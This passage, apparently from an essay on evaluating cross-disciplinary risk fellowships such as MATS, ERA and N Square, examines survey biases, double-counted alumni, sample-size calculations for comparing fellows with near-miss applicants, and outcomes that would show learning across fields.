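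Unlike N Square's funders, the European Leadership Network chose its measures for NEVER in advance. It planned to collect feedback from participants and others, count the university students the project reached and the recommendations it produced, and ask decision-makers what they thought of those recommendations. The project's page lists these measures but no results.

Of these measures, decision-makers' opinions would be the most useful, particularly if an official could name a recommendation that had changed a decision. The number of recommendations is nearly useless, since a group can raise it by writing a longer report. None of the measures would show whether a biologist in the network had learned anything from a nuclear analyst.

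### Careers after a fellowship

Career changes are easier to check than feelings, but it is even less clear whether a programme caused them. N Square names about a dozen people from its network who went on to new posts, including several senior ones in the American government. One is Deborah Rosenblum, who became an assistant secretary of defense. She was already executive vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative when she joined the fellowship, so she might well have been a candidate without it. The evidence for N Square's influence is stronger for people who changed direction, such as the corporate lawyer who moved into nuclear work.

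AI safety fellowships have tracked careers more systematically. The best known, MATS, gives researchers a mentor and 12 weeks of funding. In 2024 it surveyed everyone from its first four programmes, and Richards reports that 72 people (46%) answered. Of those, 78% were working on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) or closely related research.

That figure is impressive, but it leaves out more than half of the alumni. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in all, and 78% of the 72 who replied is 56 people. The true share would be 36% if none of the others worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the 72 replies are not enough to determine where.

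Small decisions about whom to include can also affect the results. MATS first listed five alumni working on making AI more capable, which many people in the field consider harmful. It then pointed out that two had finished after the period the survey covered and two others had replied too late to be included in the statistics, which left one person, or 1.4%.

MATS received 123 replies to a later survey, in 2025. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Asked what had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that alumni named them less often than connections and credentials is true only if the other three answers are added together.

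It matters which reading is right, because a mixed fellowship could probably teach skills as well as a specialised one but might give a weaker credential. For example, a nuclear think tank may not know how to judge a fellowship on existential risk, whereas an AI company knows what a place at MATS means.

Public profiles avoid part of the problem with surveys because they don't depend on people responding. Of 647 people from nine AI fellowships whose profiles were compiled by hand in 2025, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among ERA's alumni, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. Several programmes may therefore be counting the same career as a success. If someone attends ERA, then MATS, and then joins a research group, both programmes can truthfully report an alumnus in AI safety, although the field has gained at most one new researcher.

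MATS now advertises that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. But most people who apply for a programme like this already want such a job, and mentors pick the applicants most likely to get one, so one would expect a high percentage even if the training added nothing. A cross-field programme would also need to measure whether people had learned from a different field, which is harder to establish than whether they work in AI safety.

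### A comparison with people who just missed out

A programme with many more good applicants than places could estimate its effect on participants with fairly little effort. It would rank the applicants, then follow the 20 lowest-ranked applicants it admitted and the 20 highest-ranked it turned down. The two groups should be similar in ability and ambition, so a large difference between them two years later would probably be due to the programme.

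Suppose the outcome is whether someone has completed a piece of work that uses a method from another field, and that 30% of the rejected group have done so. Chance alone could easily produce a gap between two groups of 20. Researchers usually want a test that would find an effect by mistake only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level), and would detect a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

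$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate of the rejected group, $p_1$ is that of the fellows, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_0 = 0.30$ and 20 people in each group, $p_1$ has to be about 0.73. In other words, the programme would have to raise the number of successes from 6 in 20 to 14 or 15 before the test could reliably detect it.

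Hardly any training programme has so large an effect. A rise from 30% to 50% would be an excellent result, and a test this size would miss it about three times out of four. Its organisers might then conclude that a very good programme had failed. Larger groups can detect smaller improvements:

| People in each group | Success rate the fellows would need, if the rejected group's is 30% |
|---|---|
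| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 200 | 43% |
| 400 | 39% |

Some programmes have enough applicants to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and around 600 reached the last stage for about 120 places. Each MATS mentor ranks a separate list, so a fair comparison should be between people on the same list. ERA had 556 applicants in 2023 and accepted 31. The Nuclear Futures Fellowship took only eight fellows in 2026. With eight people in each group, the success rate would have to rise from 30% to more than 90% for the effect to be detectable.

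Many of the rejected applicants will find another fellowship, especially in AI, which shrinks the difference between them and the accepted group. The comparison is still useful, because a funder wants to know what a place adds to the options a good applicant already has. The organisers should therefore record what the rejected applicants did instead.

Following up with applicants is harder. People who didn't get a place have little reason to answer a survey from the programme that turned them down, and if only those who later did well reply, the comparison becomes useless. Checking public profiles and publications would help, as would a small payment for answering. The organisers should also choose which outcome to measure before they look at any results, or they will be tempted to pick whichever makes the fellows look best.

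The last people admitted will still be slightly stronger than the first people rejected, at least in the selectors' opinion. A lottery would remove this difference. If selectors can't choose between 40 applicants for the last 20 places, they could draw names, much as the mentoring programme for economics professors did. Some organisers will dislike leaving places to chance, but their choices at the margin are already nearly arbitrary, and a lottery would help them learn whether the programme works.

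Neither design would show whether mixing the fields helped, because fellows also get money, a mentor and several weeks to work, and any of these could explain their success. To test the effect of mixing, a programme could admit everyone in the usual way, then randomly assign each fellow to a weekly discussion group with people from either the same field or all four, keeping everything else the same. ERA ran both kinds of group in 2023 but let fellows choose, so those who joined the mixed ones were probably already more curious about other fields.

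### Pooling the results

Few cross-field programmes will ever have 100 fellows to compare with 100 near misses. But if five programmes each followed 20 fellows and 20 near misses, their pooled results would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to about 49%. One programme could also combine five years of its own results, but it might change its subject in that time, as ERA and Chicago's XLab did.

Davidovich and Washington (2026) describe an attempt at this kind of cooperation in *IFN 2026 Impact Study*. Their organisation, IREX, persuaded 23 fellowship programmes in subjects such as education, libraries and peacebuilding to collect evidence together. IREX drew up shared questionnaires with them, held training workshops and offered most of them $1,000 or $1,500 for taking part. Six received up to $15,000 for their own research. The study reached 1,630 alumni and partners in 141 countries, far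 more than any single fellowship could reach.

Its findings are encouraging for programmes that rely on fellows to teach one another. In 70% of the passages where alumni described changing an institution, they also mentioned learning from their peers. But this only shows that alumni often brought up the two subjects together. Davidovich and Washington say that their methods can't establish cause, and that alumni may have exaggerated their achievements.

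One of the 23 programmes used a control group. The University Administration Support Program trains academic and administrative staff at African research universities. Its evaluators found that participants who did more activities with others from the programme reported larger gains in confidence. But nobody assigned these activities at random, and participants may have started more of them because they were gaining confidence. Confidence is also a poor measure of how well people do their jobs.

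Fellowships on existential risk could easily avoid this study's weaknesses. Each programme chose whom to ask and whether to use surveys or interviews, and most asked whoever was easy to reach. More than a quarter of the participants came from a single programme, the Rotary Peace Fellowship, and too few programmes shared participants' personal details for the researchers to compare men with women or one region with another. The risk fellowships would need to agree on one outcome, one date for measuring it and one rule for deciding whom to follow. They should compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection within each programme before combining the differences. Otherwise a programme with unusually strong applicants could make the whole group look effective.

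Sharing records would also prevent people who had been through several programmes from being counted twice. But fellowships compete for the same funders, and no organiser wants to run the one whose fellows did no better than the people it rejected. A funder that supports several fellowships could overcome this reluctance by asking all of them for the same data. Coefficient Giving could start with the programmes it has funded in Cambridge and Chicago.

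### What would count as learning across fields?

None of this is worth much unless the programmes measure the right thing. Friendships and good attendance make learning possible but don't show that any took place. A nuclear fellow who moves into AI safety has changed jobs, which may or may not involve bringing any nuclear knowledge along. These outcomes would be more convincing:

- A fellow uses a method from another risk field that they didn't know when they applied, and can say where they learned it. A specialist from the original field confirms that they used it properly.
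- People from different fields finish a piece of work together at least a year after the programme, and it needed what each of them knew.
- Fellows who read a new problem from their own field suggest a useful comparison with another field without a hint, and can explain what is wrong with a misleading one. This adapts Gick and Holyoak's experiments, and a programme could run it at the beginning and end with different problems.
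- An employer changes how it works because of something a fellow brought back, and a colleague who wasn't in the programme confirms it.

Some well-known successes would fail these tests. Claire Dennis already knew about environmental agreements when she came to Cambridge, and the nuclear specialist who discovered blockchain through N Square learned about it from a training company, not from anyone working on another risk. Penrose comes closer to passing, having gathered ideas about nuclear security from people in other fields, though the techniques for gathering them came from futurists.

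To apply the first test, a programme has to know what its fellows could do before they joined. It could add one question to the application form about which methods from other fields applicants have used, then ask every applicant the same question two years later, including those it turned down.
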